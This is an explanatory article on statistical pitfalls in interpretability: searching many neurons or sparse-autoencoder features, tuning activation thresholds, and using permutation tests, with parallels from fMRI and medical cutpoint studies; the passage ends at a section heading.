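# Multiple comparisons and selective inference in claims that a neuron encodes a concept

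## What it means to say a neuron encodes a concept, and why searching misleads

A neural network computes by passing numbers through layers of simple units. Interpretability research tries to work out what those numbers stand for, and many of its findings take the form "this neuron encodes sentiment" or "this feature encodes deception". Researchers usually get such findings by searching. They record thousands of units on labelled texts, pick the unit that fits the concept best, and report how well it fits. But the best of thousands of fits looks good even if every unit is noise. Statisticians call this the multiple comparisons problem, and they call methods that stay valid when researchers use the data to choose the question selective inference.

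### Neurons, features and concepts

A neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the layer below, applies a simple function to it, and outputs a single number, called its activation. A language model, which predicts how a text continues, produces one activation per neuron for every token (a word or part of a word). To get one number per prompt, a researcher can take the maximum or mean of the neuron's activations across the prompt's tokens.

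Neurons turn out to be awkward things to label. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Their remedy was a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained to rewrite the first network's activations as a sum of a few out of many learned directions:

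x ≈ b + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + …

Here x is the list of a layer's activations on one token, b is a constant, each d is a direction, and each f is the strength of that direction on that token, which is zero most of the time. A direction together with its strength on each input is a feature. The layer had 512 neurons, and the autoencoders had between 512 and 131,072 features, so replacing muddled neurons with features also gives the researcher far more candidates to search. The statistics are the same for neurons and features, so "unit" here means either one.

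A concept here is a property that inputs have or lack. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) identify a concept with the set of inputs it applies to. A unit is also active on a set of inputs, so the two sets can be compared. They point out that a search can start from the concept or from the unit, and that the two searches can give different results. A researcher who starts from "tiger" may find a unit that is active on every picture of a tiger, while one who starts from that unit may find that it is also active on cars.

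### Scoring a unit against chance

Suppose a researcher has a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features and 200 prompts, of which 100 have a concept, such as asking for medical advice, and 100 lack it. The researcher scores each feature by its AUC (area under the curve). There are 100 × 100 = 10,000 ways to pair a prompt that has the concept with one that lacks it. AUC is the share of those pairs in which the prompt with the concept has the higher activation, with ties counting half. A score of 1 means the feature separates the two groups perfectly, and 0.5 is what random scores would give on average.

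To call a score better than chance, the researcher needs a null hypothesis, which states precisely what it means for there to be no effect. For a single feature, the natural null hypothesis is that the labels are unrelated to the activations, so every way of assigning the 100 concept labels among the 200 prompts is equally likely. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis holds, of a score at least as high as the observed one. By convention, many fields call a result significant when p is below 0.05. The p-value is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true. It also applies to one test of one unit that the researcher named in advance, and searching across units violates that condition.

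Rejecting a different null hypothesis supports a different conclusion. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026), which looks for single-concept neurons in models of tabular data, uses the null hypothesis that no neuron is preferentially associated with any concept and no concept with any neuron. It also assumes that scores are independent and identically distributed across neurons. Rejecting this null for a neuron means that the neuron stands out from the others. If every neuron in a layer tracked the concept moderately well, a test could reject the shuffled-label null for all of them without rejecting this null for any.

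### Four claims inside one word

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, describes probing classifiers, small models that predict a property from a network's activations, as a way to assess whether the activations "encode" particular information. This is a modest use of the word, and both readers and authors often take it to mean more. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) sorts the ways neuroscientists, philosophers and computer scientists speak of representation into three levels: a state that carries information about something, a state that carries it in a usable form, and a state that the system actually uses. At the most permissive level, a person's heart rate represents their excitement.

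For a single unit picked out of a trained network, four claims are worth keeping apart.

Association is the claim that the unit's activation tends to differ between inputs with the concept and inputs without it. The evidence for it is a score on labelled inputs that is better than chance after we correct for the search that found the unit.

Specificity is the claim that the unit tracks this concept rather than something that happens to accompany it. If the prompts asking for medical advice are longer than the others, a feature that tracks length will have a high AUC. Showing specificity requires inputs that differ only in the concept, and tests of other concepts on the same unit. *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?* (Gale, Martin and Bowers, 2018) uses a very strict standard, under which a neuron is selective for a category only if its activations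 on members of the category do not overlap with its activations on everything else. The paper also notes that any such test covers only the inputs somebody thought to try. A human neuron responded selectively to pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston, but the experimenters showed the patient only about 100 images, and a later estimate put the number of other images that would drive the neuron at between 50 and 150.

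Bricken and colleagues give a good example of evidence for specificity. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the tokens in their data, but 81% of the tokens that activated one of their features and 98% of those that activated it strongly. They acknowledge that they chose features that were easy to analyse this way.

A stronger claim is that the neuron learned the concept, meaning that training produced the association. The association alone doesn't show this. Texts with the concept contain different words from texts without it, so even a network with random weights can respond to them differently. Testing the claim requires running the same analysis on an untrained network for comparison. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) found nominally significant "sentiment" units in such a network.

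Finally, a claim can be about use, meaning that the model relies on the unit when it produces its output. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses a criterion of this kind from the philosopher Harding, which requires that a system use the information in a pattern of activations to perform some task. Showing use requires an intervention such as ablation, which means removing the unit's contribution and recording what changes.

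A feature can reliably track a concept and still have little effect on a model's output. Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026), in *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, trained sparse autoencoders on PolarBERT, a network that estimates the direction of neutrinos from flashes of light in Antarctic ice. They found features for the brightness of an event and the quality of the signal, and these passed tests on held-out events, comparisons with matched controls, and replication across separately trained autoencoders. Removing the features barely changed the predicted direction, although replacing the whole activation with its average shifted it by 56° on average. But when they trained a second output head on the same frozen network to predict the size of the directional error, that head did depend on brightness and quality features. So whether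 the model "uses" a feature depends on the task. The direction head relied mostly on one stable axis that had no simple physical name, so an axis can also matter a great deal without encoding any concept on the researcher's list.

More data supporting one of these claims will not establish another. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes estimation error, which includes missing corrections for multiple comparisons, from a mismatch between the quantity measured and the claim made. Its example of a mismatch is a paper showing that a concept is linearly decodable from activations and reporting this as evidence that the network computes the concept. Testing ten thousand prompts would reduce the estimation error but would not fix the mismatch.

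### What a search multiplies

The family is the full set of comparisons among which a reported result was found. Even a small family can substantially raise the chance of a false alarm. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes an experiment with three factors that have two, three and three levels. This design yields seven main and interaction effects. If each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁷, or about 30%.

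Interpretability searches have many more dimensions than this. Researchers can vary the unit, the layer, the concept, the set of prompts, the training run of the autoencoder, and the activation threshold above which a unit counts as "on", and each of these multiplies the number of comparisons. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adopts a scheme in which any method for labelling neurons combines three choices: how to summarise the neuron's activity, how to decide where the concept is present, and which measure of similarity to apply. Researchers can also vary each of these choices until the result looks right.

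The same paper treats neuron labelling as the inverse of machine learning. Ordinary learning searches for a function that fits a fixed concept, whereas neuron labelling searches for a concept that fits a fixed function, since the network already exists. Both show the familiar gap between performance on the data that guided the search and performance on fresh data.

Choices that a researcher tried and dropped also belong in the family of comparisons, and these are the hardest to count. *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings* describes how brain researchers often alternate between "preliminary" plots and "preliminary" tests over several months, until they lose track of which came first. Researchers can undercount their searches without intending to mislead anyone. For example, someone who finds the top features under AUC dull, then switches to another score and finds a striking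 one, will probably forget to count the first search.

The practical defence is to write the family down before computing any scores. For the running example the entry might read:

> The search covers all 16,384 features of one autoencoder from one training run, at layer 12. The concept is a request for medical advice, and the labels are final before anyone looks at activations. For each of the 200 prompts in file A, a feature's activation is its maximum over tokens. Each feature is scored by AUC, with only high activations counting as evidence for the concept, which makes 16,384 comparisons.

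If the researcher also tries the mean over tokens, the count becomes 32,768. With eleven more layers and a second set of prompts, it reaches 786,432. This overstates the true size of the search, because the maximum and the mean of the same activations mostly agree. Reporting the count is still better than omitting it, because readers can then allow for the overestimate.

*Certified Topological Interaction in Neural Representations* (2026) tests for a topological relation between pairs of classes across many layers and stages of training. For one group of tests, it defines a family as the 45 class pairs from one training seed, one layer and one step between epochs. In that group, 2,707 results passed the paper's main procedure. A stricter correction kept 254, all from the first step of training. The paper reports that its claim about early training survives the stricter correction but a claim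 about a later stage does not. Because the paper states its family, a reader who thinks it should be larger can redo the correction.

Some choices do not enlarge the family of comparisons, because the researcher makes them without seeing how well anything fits the concept. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues compared autoencoders of several sizes and sparsity levels, but they chose among them by how well each reconstructed the network's activations, before using any concept labels. Trying a hundred settings this way would not have made a spurious match to "brightness" more likely.

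### How good the best of 16,384 noise features looks

Suppose that no feature in the running example has anything to do with the concept. How high will the top score be?

Start with one feature. Rank the 200 prompts by its activation, from 1 to 200, and assume there are no ties. Under the null hypothesis the 100 prompts with the concept hold a random 100 of those ranks. A single random rank has variance (200² − 1)/12 = 3,333.25. The sum of 100 ranks, drawn without replacement, has variance 100 × 3,333.25 × 100/199 = 167,500, which gives a standard deviation of about 409. AUC is this sum minus a constant, divided by the 10,000 pairs, so its standard deviation is 409/10,000 = 0.041. With n₁ prompts that have the concept and n₀ that lack it, the general formula is

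SD(AUC) = √[(n₁ + n₀ + 1) / (12·n₁·n₀)].

With this many prompts, the chance distribution is nearly normal, so a single noise feature chosen in advance will fall between 0.42 and 0.58 about 95% of the time.

Suppose a search picks the highest-scoring of 16,384 independent features. On a normal curve, each feature has a 1/16,384 chance of scoring more than 3.84 standard deviations above the mean, so on average one of them does. The highest score averages slightly more, 3.98 standard deviations above the mean, because it sometimes lands far above 3.84 but rarely far below. The best feature's expected score is therefore 0.5 + 3.98 × 0.041, or about 0.66.

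A researcher who tested this top-scoring feature without accounting for the search would get a p-value of about 0.00005. But among 16,384 noise features, about 0.8 (16,384 × 0.00005) should score this high by chance.

With only 20 prompts of each kind, the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.092, and the same multiplier of 3.98 puts the best noise feature at an AUC of about 0.87. The normal approximation slightly overstates this, because AUC cannot exceed 1 and its exact distribution has thinner tails. Correcting for this lowers the figure to about 0.85, which would still pass for a good detector in most papers.

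Searching over concepts as well makes the problem worse, but slowly. If the researcher also has labels for 1,000 unrelated concepts, each splitting the 200 prompts in half, the family grows to 16,384,000 comparisons and the best score rises to about 0.72.

| Search, with 100 + 100 prompts | Comparisons | Standard deviations above chance | Best AUC from noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature, named in advance | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
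| 100 features | 100 | 2.5 | 0.60 |
| One autoencoder | 16,384 | 4.0 | 0.66 |
| 32 layers, one autoencoder each | 524,288 | 4.7 | 0.69 |
| One autoencoder, 1,000 concepts | 16,384,000 | 5.4 | 0.72 |

Making a thousand times more comparisons raised the best score by 0.06, while cutting the number of prompts to a fifth raised it by about 0.2. The number of labelled examples therefore often matters more than the number of units searched when judging a claim about a unit. An AUC of 0.95 on 100 and 100 prompts is 11 standard deviations above chance, and a search of this size would not produce it by chance. A unit with that score is associated with the labels, though the score doesn't show whether the association is specific to the concept, was learned, or is used by the model.

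Real features are not independent. Bricken and colleagues, for example, found several that were active on Arabic script. Two features that always rise and fall together provide only one opportunity for a high score by luck, so the figure of 0.66 is close to a worst case. The correction is small, however. If the 16,384 features behaved like a tenth as many independent ones, the best would still score about 0.64. Brain imaging has the same issue because neighbouring points in a scan resemble each other. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging* describes one standard method, which estimates the smoothness of the image and counts "resolution elements" instead of raw points.

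Correlation between features doesn't change the average number of false hits, which is about 16 for 16,384 noise features at a cutoff of p < 0.001. But correlation makes the hits come in clumps, so many searches find few or none, and occasionally one finds dozens that all seem to confirm one another.

The spread of 0.041 applies to features that vary over most of the prompts, not to sparse ones. A feature that is zero on all but five of the 200 prompts cannot score above 0.525, even if all five have the concept.

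### The dead salmon and circular analysis

Neuroscience ran into this problem about fifteen years before interpretability did. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) records a signal related to blood oxygen in tens of thousands of small cubes of brain, or voxels, and researchers commonly test every voxel for a difference between two conditions. In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) scanned a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people in social situations and asking it what emotion the people were feeling. They compared the signal during photographs with the signal during rest, at an uncorrected threshold of p < 0.001. Of 8,064 voxels, 16 were significant, including a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity. Chance alone would produce about eight at that threshold. After correction for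 multiple comparisons, no voxels were significant, even at a permitted error rate of 25%.

The salmon study made fun of a real habit, reporting fMRI results without correcting for multiple comparisons. In the journal version, Bennett, Baird and colleagues found that 74% of the 2008 fMRI papers in *NeuroImage* had made the correction, as had between 60% and 75% in four other journals and 9 of 42 presentations at one conference poster session. *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies* cites a later count in which 41% of 241 studies reported no formal correction. The salmon study showed that fMRI gave the right answer once the analysis allowed for the number of tests, but people still cite it as proof that fMRI cannot be trusted, a misreading that *Go Figure* criticizes.

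Correction settles whether there is an effect, but not how large it is. A second group of critics, Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, addressed the size of effects in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*. They used "double dipping" to mean selecting voxels with a data set and then measuring the effect in those voxels with the same data. They found at least one such analysis in 57 of the 134 fMRI papers that five leading journals published in 2008.

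A search over features can go wrong in the same way as the analysis they demonstrated. Volunteers had looked at pictures of objects while performing one of two judgment tasks. The team used all the data to pick voxels that differed between any two conditions. They then split the data into a training half and a test half, and tried to decode from those voxels which task the volunteer was doing and which category of object was on the screen. Both decoders were above 90% accurate, but so was the same analysis of random numbers. When the team selected voxels without using the test half, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. In the real data, task decoding also fell to chance, while object category decoding fell to about 75% and stayed significant, so the first analysis had made a real effect and a non-existent one look equally strong.

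Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009), in *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, asked the researchers behind 55 papers how they had obtained correlations between brain activity and personality that often exceeded 0.8. Of the 53 who answered, 28 had selected voxels because their activity correlated with the personality measure, then reported the correlation in those same voxels. To show the effect of this selection, Vul and colleagues compared temperature readings from one weather station in Alaska with 3,315 stocks over ten trading days. The stocks that matched best had an average correlation of −0.87 with the temperatures.

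*Big Correlations in Little Studies* (2009), a commentary on that paper, accepts that the correlations were grossly inflated but attributes this mainly to small samples combined with strict corrections. The running example suggests that this explanation is a strong one. Take a feature whose true AUC is 0.75. With 100 prompts in each group, the cutoff that allows a 5% chance of any false hit among 16,384 features is about 0.69, and the feature will usually pass with a score close to its true one. With 20 prompts in each group, the cutoff rises to about 0.9, so the feature can pass only if chance inflates its score, and the paper will then report an AUC of about 0.9 or more.

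## Choosing a score and an activation threshold

AUC depends only on the order of a feature's activations, so the running example has not yet needed a threshold above which the feature counts as "on". Most everyday claims, such as that a feature fires on requests for medical advice, do need one. The choice of threshold affects how good the match looks, and even which concept the feature seems to match. It is also one more thing a researcher can adjust until the result looks good.

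### Scores with and without a threshold

Once a threshold is set, every input falls into one of four groups. An input with the concept is a hit if the unit is on and a miss if it is off. An input without the concept is a false alarm if the unit is on and a correct rejection if it is off. Most of the common scores are ratios computed from the sizes of these groups. The last column below gives the score of a unit that is always on when a share p of the inputs has the concept.

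| Score | Definition | Needs a threshold? | Always-on unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | hits / (hits + false alarms) | Yes | p |
| Recall, or sensitivity | hits / (hits + misses) | Yes | 1 |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | Yes | 2p/(1 + p) |
| Intersection over union (IoU) | hits / (hits + misses + false alarms) | Yes | p |
| Accuracy | (hits + correct rejections) / all inputs | Yes | p |
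| AUC | share of pairs in the right order, ties counting half | No | 0.5 |

F1 always equals 2 × IoU/(1 + IoU), so the two rank units identically and differ only in scale.

An F1 score is hard to interpret without p, the share of inputs that have the concept. On the running example's balanced prompts, the always-on unit carries no information but has an F1 of 0.67, compared with about 0.5 for a unit that is on for a random half of the prompts. Tuning a threshold to maximize F1 on balanced data always gives at least 0.67, because one of the available thresholds lies below every activation and makes the unit always on. If only 1% of inputs have the concept, the always-on unit has an F1 of 0.02, and 0.67 would be a strong result.

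Precision depends on p too, and balanced data inflate it. Suppose a feature is on for 90 of the 100 medical prompts and 5 of the 100 others, a precision of 95%. Now suppose that in ordinary use one prompt in 1,000 asks for medical advice. Out of 100,000 prompts, the feature is on for 90 of the 100 medical ones and 4,995 of the others, so its precision is under 2%, although its recall and AUC haven't changed.

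Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested 18 scores for a related weakness. They started from the right concept for a neuron and deleted half of its labels at random, to imitate a description that is too narrow. In a second test they added random false labels until the concept was twice its size, to imitate a description that is too broad. A usable score should drop both times. Only five did so reliably: F1, IoU, correlation, cosine similarity, and the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC), which summarizes precision across all thresholds. (Readers of the paper should know that it treats the concept as a prediction of the neuron's activation, so its "recall" is precision in the usual sense, and the reverse.)

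AUC as defined here, which the paper calls inverse AUC, failed the first test because it dropped noticeably for only 53% of neurons. The reason is clear for a unit that is on exactly when the concept is present. Deleting half the concept's labels lowers the unit's AUC from 1 to 1 − p/(4 − 2p), where p is the fraction of inputs that have the concept. That is 0.83 on balanced data but 0.9997 when one input in 1,000 has the concept, while F1 falls to 0.67 in both cases. So AUC suits the 100 and 100 prompts of the running example, but it is a poor guide to how broad a rare concept should be.

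*Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (Bykov, Kopf and colleagues, 2023) describes INVERT, which labels a neuron with whichever combination of concepts has the highest AUC. This search tends to select narrow labels, so they added a minimum for the share of images a label must cover. For one neuron in an image network, a label combining three specific types of vehicle had an AUC of 0.96 but covered only 0.3% of the images. With the minimum set at 1%, INVERT returned a broader description of large vehicles, with an AUC of 0.82.

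### The cut-offs in Network Dissection

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, set the pattern for labelling units by overlap. They studied image networks in which each unit produces a map of activations over the positions in a picture, using a collection of pictures labelled for 1,197 concepts, many of them pixel by pixel. They set each unit's threshold at the activation level it exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across the whole collection. They then enlarged the unit's map to the size of the picture, counted the unit as on wherever the map exceeded the threshold, and computed the IoU with each concept. The unit was labelled with the concept that had the highest IoU, and counted as a detector if that IoU was above 0.04.

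An IoU of 0.04 is a lenient threshold for small concepts. Suppose a concept covers 0.5% of the pixels and the unit is "on" for the same share. The unit passes if 7.7% of its active pixels lie on the concept. That is about 15 times the overlap expected by chance, so the association may well be real, but more than 90% of the active pixels lie outside the concept. For large concepts, the threshold can be impossible to reach. If sky covers 20% of the pixels and a unit is on for 0.5% of them, its IoU is only 0.025 even when all its active pixels are sky.

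Bau and colleagues state that their qualitative results do not depend on the 0.04 cutoff, because other values change the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks. That is a fair defence of comparisons between networks, their main interest, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether a particular unit detects buses. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, looked at the units with the highest overlap for "bus" in three networks. The units were more active on buses on average, but none came close to separating pictures of buses from other pictures. Separating whole pictures is a different test from matching pixels, and arguably a harsher one, but it is closer to what most people would understand by "bus detector".

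The 0.5% cut-off depends on the unit's activations and not on the concept labels, so it cannot fit noise in the labels. But it partly determines what the unit appears to mean. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, the journal version of the paper, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) show one unit that responds to paintings and another that responds to horses. With a looser threshold, both respond to the colour brown. Across a layer, looser thresholds produced more labels for colours, textures and large regions, while a tighter one found fewer objects. They chose 0.5% because it brings out specific concepts, which is reasonable if that is the aim.

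La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, object that the cut-off is arbitrary and gives only a partial view of a neuron. They divide each neuron's activations into ranges and find a label for every range. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024), a thesis that uses the same approach, describes a neuron whose ranges matched windmills, closets and amusement parks. The highest range in the thesis was somewhat wider than Network Dissection's and its labels were as good or better, so moderate changes at the top did no harm. There was little to label near zero, where 93% of the lowest ranges in one network got only a default label, compared with 37% of the next lowest and none of the two highest. A claim such as "this neuron detects windmills" may therefore be true only of the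 neuron's strongest activations, and it should state the range.

### What it costs to tune the threshold

Tuning the threshold on the labelled data brings back the problem that the 0.5% rule avoids. The running example allows an exact calculation. For one noise feature, we can sort the 200 prompts from most to least active, assuming no ties. With the threshold above them all, the feature is always off and gives the right answer on the 100 prompts without the concept. As the threshold moves down past one prompt at a time, each prompt with the concept adds a right answer and each prompt without it removes one. The count goes up 100 times and down 100 times, so it ends at 100, where it began. The best accuracy is the highest count in this walk divided by 200.

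The height of the peak above the starting point, divided by 100, is the largest gap between the unit's recall and its false-alarm rate at any threshold. Statisticians call this the one-sided Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, D, and Gale and colleagues use it under the name "maximum informedness". So on balanced data

best accuracy = 0.5 + D/2.

If the labels are unrelated to the activations, every order of ups and downs is equally likely. The chance that the walk rises at least k steps above its start is then

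C(200, 100 − k) / C(200, 100) ≈ e^(−k²/100),

where C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r things from n. The average peak is 8.4 steps, so an average noise feature reaches an accuracy of 54% once somebody has tuned its threshold. The best of 16,384 independent noise features peaks at about 31 steps, or 66%.

For comparison, suppose the researcher counts each feature as on when its activation exceeds its median. The average noise feature then scores 50%, with a standard deviation of 3.5 points, and the best of 16,384 scores about 64%. Tuning the thresholds raises the average score by four points but the best score by only two. A tuned noise feature is about six times as likely to reach a given score around 65% as one with a median threshold. Tuning every threshold therefore raises the best noise score about as much as searching six times as many features would, which is a modest effect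 compared with that of the search itself.

Tuning the threshold distorts the result more when the researcher names one feature in advance instead of searching for one. With a median cut, a noise feature has a 5% chance of exceeding an accuracy of 55.8%, so that is roughly the cutoff for a one-sided 5% test. With a tuned threshold, the false positive rate at the same cutoff is e^(−11.7²/100), or about 26%.

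Small samples also increase the inflation from threshold tuning. With 20 prompts of each kind, tuning raises the accuracy of an average noise feature to 59% and that of the best of 16,384 to about 83%. Sparse features leave less room for tuning, because a feature active on only five prompts has at most six distinct thresholds.

### "Optimal" cutpoints in medicine

Cancer researchers have tuned thresholds this way for decades. They measure a marker in patients' tumours, try each possible cut between "high" and "low", and report the cut that best separates long from short survival. In 1982, Miller and Siegmund showed that the usual significance levels are wrong if researchers compare two samples using the cut that maximizes the chi-square statistic, a standard measure of association in a two-by-two table. They also tabulated correct levels for large samples.

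*Dangers of Using "Optimal" Cutpoints in the Evaluation of Prognostic Factors* (Altman, Lausen and colleagues, 1994) is the warning that cancer researchers usually cite. Altman restated its findings in *Suboptimal analysis using 'optimal' cutpoints* (1998) because papers were still ignoring them. Using an "optimal" cutpoint raises the false-positive rate from 5% to around 40%, and a reported p of 0.002 corresponds to a true p of about 0.05. His example was a breast cancer study from a recent issue of the journal. Correction raised its p-values for two markers from 0.0224 to 0.29 and from 0.0028 to 0.06.

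The error rate is 40% here and only a quarter in the running example, probably mainly because the statistic used to choose the cut is different. A cut near either end of the ranking moves few prompts from one side to the other, so it can hardly raise accuracy. A p-value allows for the position of the cut, which makes extreme cuts much more likely to be chosen. Anyone who tunes a feature's threshold by p-value should expect an error rate closer to Altman's.

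Tuned cuts also fail to carry over from one data set to another. *TMEM164 mRNA in Adult Glioblastoma* (2026) tuned a cut on the activity of one gene in three groups of brain tumour patients. At the best cut in one group, high activity was associated with worse survival (p = 0.0041, or 0.094 after correction), but at the best cut in another group, it was associated with better survival.

The nearest medical parallel to a search over features comes from *False Discovery Rates in PET and CT Studies with Texture Features* (Chalkidou, O’Doherty and Marsden, 2015), which reviews 15 studies that used texture measurements from tumour scans to predict patient outcomes. The studies had 44 patients and 38 hypotheses on average, and at least nine of them also tuned a cutpoint. Chalkidou and colleagues estimated the average chance of a false positive at 76% from the number of hypotheses alone. They could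 fully correct most of the studies that had not validated their results, and none of the corrected studies kept a significant result. They then took the survival data of 21 patients from one study and replaced the scan measurements with 100 columns of random numbers. Ten per cent of the columns came out as significant predictors, which is twice the nominal rate but well below Altman's 40%, perhaps because they picked the cutpoint on one kind of curve and tested it with a different statistic.

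### Avoiding the cost, or correcting for it

The simplest remedy is a score without a threshold, such as AUC, correlation or AUPRC. Oikarinen and colleagues compared scores on units whose concept they already knew, such as the output neurons of image classifiers. They checked whether the right concept for each unit outscored the wrong ones. Correlation did best at 0.88, where 1 is perfect, while F1 and IoU reached 0.81 and AUC as defined here reached 0.76. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that scores with a threshold lose information and that no single threshold suits every neuron.

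AUC does very well at telling the right concept from an unrelated one, which is much easier than telling it from a slightly narrower one. In *CoSy*, Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024) generated pictures of a concept and measured whether a neuron was more active on them than on ordinary pictures. For output neurons in two networks, the correct concept had an average AUC of 0.98 or 0.99, while random concepts averaged below 0.5.

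Some claims need a threshold because somebody intends to act when the feature is on. The researcher can fix this threshold in advance. *Categorising continuous variables* (Altman, 1991) defends cuts at the median, or into three equal groups, because the researcher specifies them without looking at the data. For a sparse autoencoder feature, zero is a natural choice because the activation is exactly zero on most inputs. A fixed quantile also works if the researcher doesn't try several and keep the best.

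Another option is to tune the threshold on some prompts and score the feature on others, so that a lucky fit to the first set cannot raise the score on the second. Oikarinen and colleagues split by neuron instead, tuning on 5% of the neurons and reporting results for the rest. That was the right split for a claim about which score works best, but a claim about one feature needs separate prompts.

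Finally, a researcher who has already tuned the threshold can correct the p-value. For accuracy on the running example, the correct p-value is the chance that the walk rises as high as it did. A tuned accuracy of 66% means a peak of 32 steps and a p-value of about 0.00003. This allows for the threshold but not for the choice of feature: among 16,384 noise features, about 0.5 should do as well. For cuts chosen by p-value, Chalkidou and colleagues give a formula from Altman's group,

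corrected p = −1.63 × p × (1 + 2.35 × ln p),

which holds for p between 0.0001 and 0.1 when the search leaves out the top and bottom 10% of values. *PrognoScan*, a database of genes and cancer survival, applies a correction of this kind to every gene it tests. A threshold tuned for F1 has no such convenient formula, but repeating the tuning on shuffled labels serves the same purpose.

The tuned accuracy is still too high after the p-value is corrected. Chalkidou and colleagues consider this the worse problem because no formula removes it. Only fresh data give a fair estimate of the effect size.

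### What a strict threshold misses

A strict threshold can mislead even if nobody tuned it. Researchers often describe a unit by the inputs that activate it most, which sets a very high threshold and judges the description on precision alone. Gale and colleagues examined a unit in AlexNet, an early image classifier. Of the 60 pictures that most activated the unit, 59 showed monarch butterflies, a precision of 98%. But the data contained 1,241 pictures of monarchs, so recall at that threshold was only 5%, and 72 of the monarchs did not activate the unit at all. At the lower threshold that maximized informedness, the unit detected most of the monarchs, but about 99% of the pictures above the threshold showed something else. Fewer than one picture in 500 showed a monarch, so even a small false-alarm rate produced far more false alarms than correct detections.

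Recall is hard to measure for most sparse autoencoder features because nobody has a list of all the inputs with the concept. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) used a method that doesn't need such a list. For each feature, they collected 15 text snippets that activate it and had a language model write ten new texts like them, without giving the model a description of the feature. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it at all. They applied this method to features from an autoencoder with about a million features, trained on Google's small language model Gemma 2 2B.

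Most features did well. But of 1,347 features with a high interpretability score, 82 were active on half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Each feature was tested on only ten texts, and a feature with a true sensitivity of 0.7 would score 0.5 or less about 15% of the time, so some of the 82 may have scored low by chance. Chance would account for only about two of the 23, even if all 1,347 features had a true sensitivity of 0.7.

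The language model might have written texts that didn't match the feature's concept. To check, Tian and colleagues had people compare new texts with the originals without knowing where each came from. The raters judged 79% of the texts that failed to activate a feature to be indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of the texts that did activate it. Because these rates are close, the failures seem to come from the features rather than from badly written texts.

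Average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in autoencoders with about 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 in those with a million. It was higher in autoencoders that let more features be active at once, as one would expect if a looser threshold captures more of the concept. One known cause of misses is absorption, in which a general feature such as "math" stays inactive because a more specific one such as "algebra" activates instead. These averages probably overstate sensitivity, because Tian and colleagues excluded any feature that was too rare to supply 15 examples or that often failed to activate when they shortened its examples. This removed 79% of the features at the largest size.

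A feature's interpretability score is a poor guide to its sensitivity, since the correlation between the two was only 0.24. If a precise but insensitive feature is used as an alarm for harmful requests, its activation is good evidence that a request is harmful, but its failure to activate is only weak evidence that a request is safe.

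## Shuffling the labels to see what chance produces

The earlier estimates of how well noise can score came from formulas that assume independent features and few tied activations. Real features break both assumptions, and some scores have no convenient formula. A permutation test instead measures how well noise scores. The researcher shuffles the labels, which breaks any real link between labels and activations, then reruns the same analysis and records how good a match it finds.

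### The permutation test

For the running example, the procedure is:

1. Run the whole analysis on the real labels and record the final score.
2. Reassign the 100 concept labels at random among the 200 prompts, leaving the activations as they are.
3. Run the same analysis on the shuffled labels and record its final score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are B shuffled scores. A common choice for B is 999.
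5. Count the shuffled scores that are at least as high as the real one, and call this number b.

The p-value is then

p = (1 + b) / (B + 1).

If the labels are unrelated to the activations, the real labelling is one more random labelling. The real score is then equally likely to take any rank among the B + 1 scores, so it falls in the top 5% only 5% of the time.

This reasoning also explains why 1 is added to both the numerator and the denominator of the p-value, because the real labelling is one of the labellings that chance could have produced. Hemerik (2026), in *Multiple Testing*, works through an example small enough to list every possibility. The weights of five cars can be matched to their fuel economy figures in 5! = 120 ways. In 29 of these, including the true one, the correlation is at least as strong as in the real data, so p = 29/120, or 0.24. Even with a perfect correlation,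 p could not have been below 1/120.

Researchers who use b/B instead will sometimes get a p-value of exactly zero. *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) describes a study of 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles and no real effects. About 30 genes will, by chance, score higher with the real labels than in any shuffle and get p = 0. No correction for multiple comparisons can remove them, because zero times any number is zero. With 999 shuffles, the same mistake would produce about 16 features with p = 0 in the running example.

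*Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves that the formula is exact if all the shuffles differ from one another and from the real labelling. Repeats make p slightly too high, which makes false positives less likely. Repeats are very unlikely here because 200 prompts allow about 9 × 10⁵⁸ labellings.

### Keeping only the best score in each shuffle

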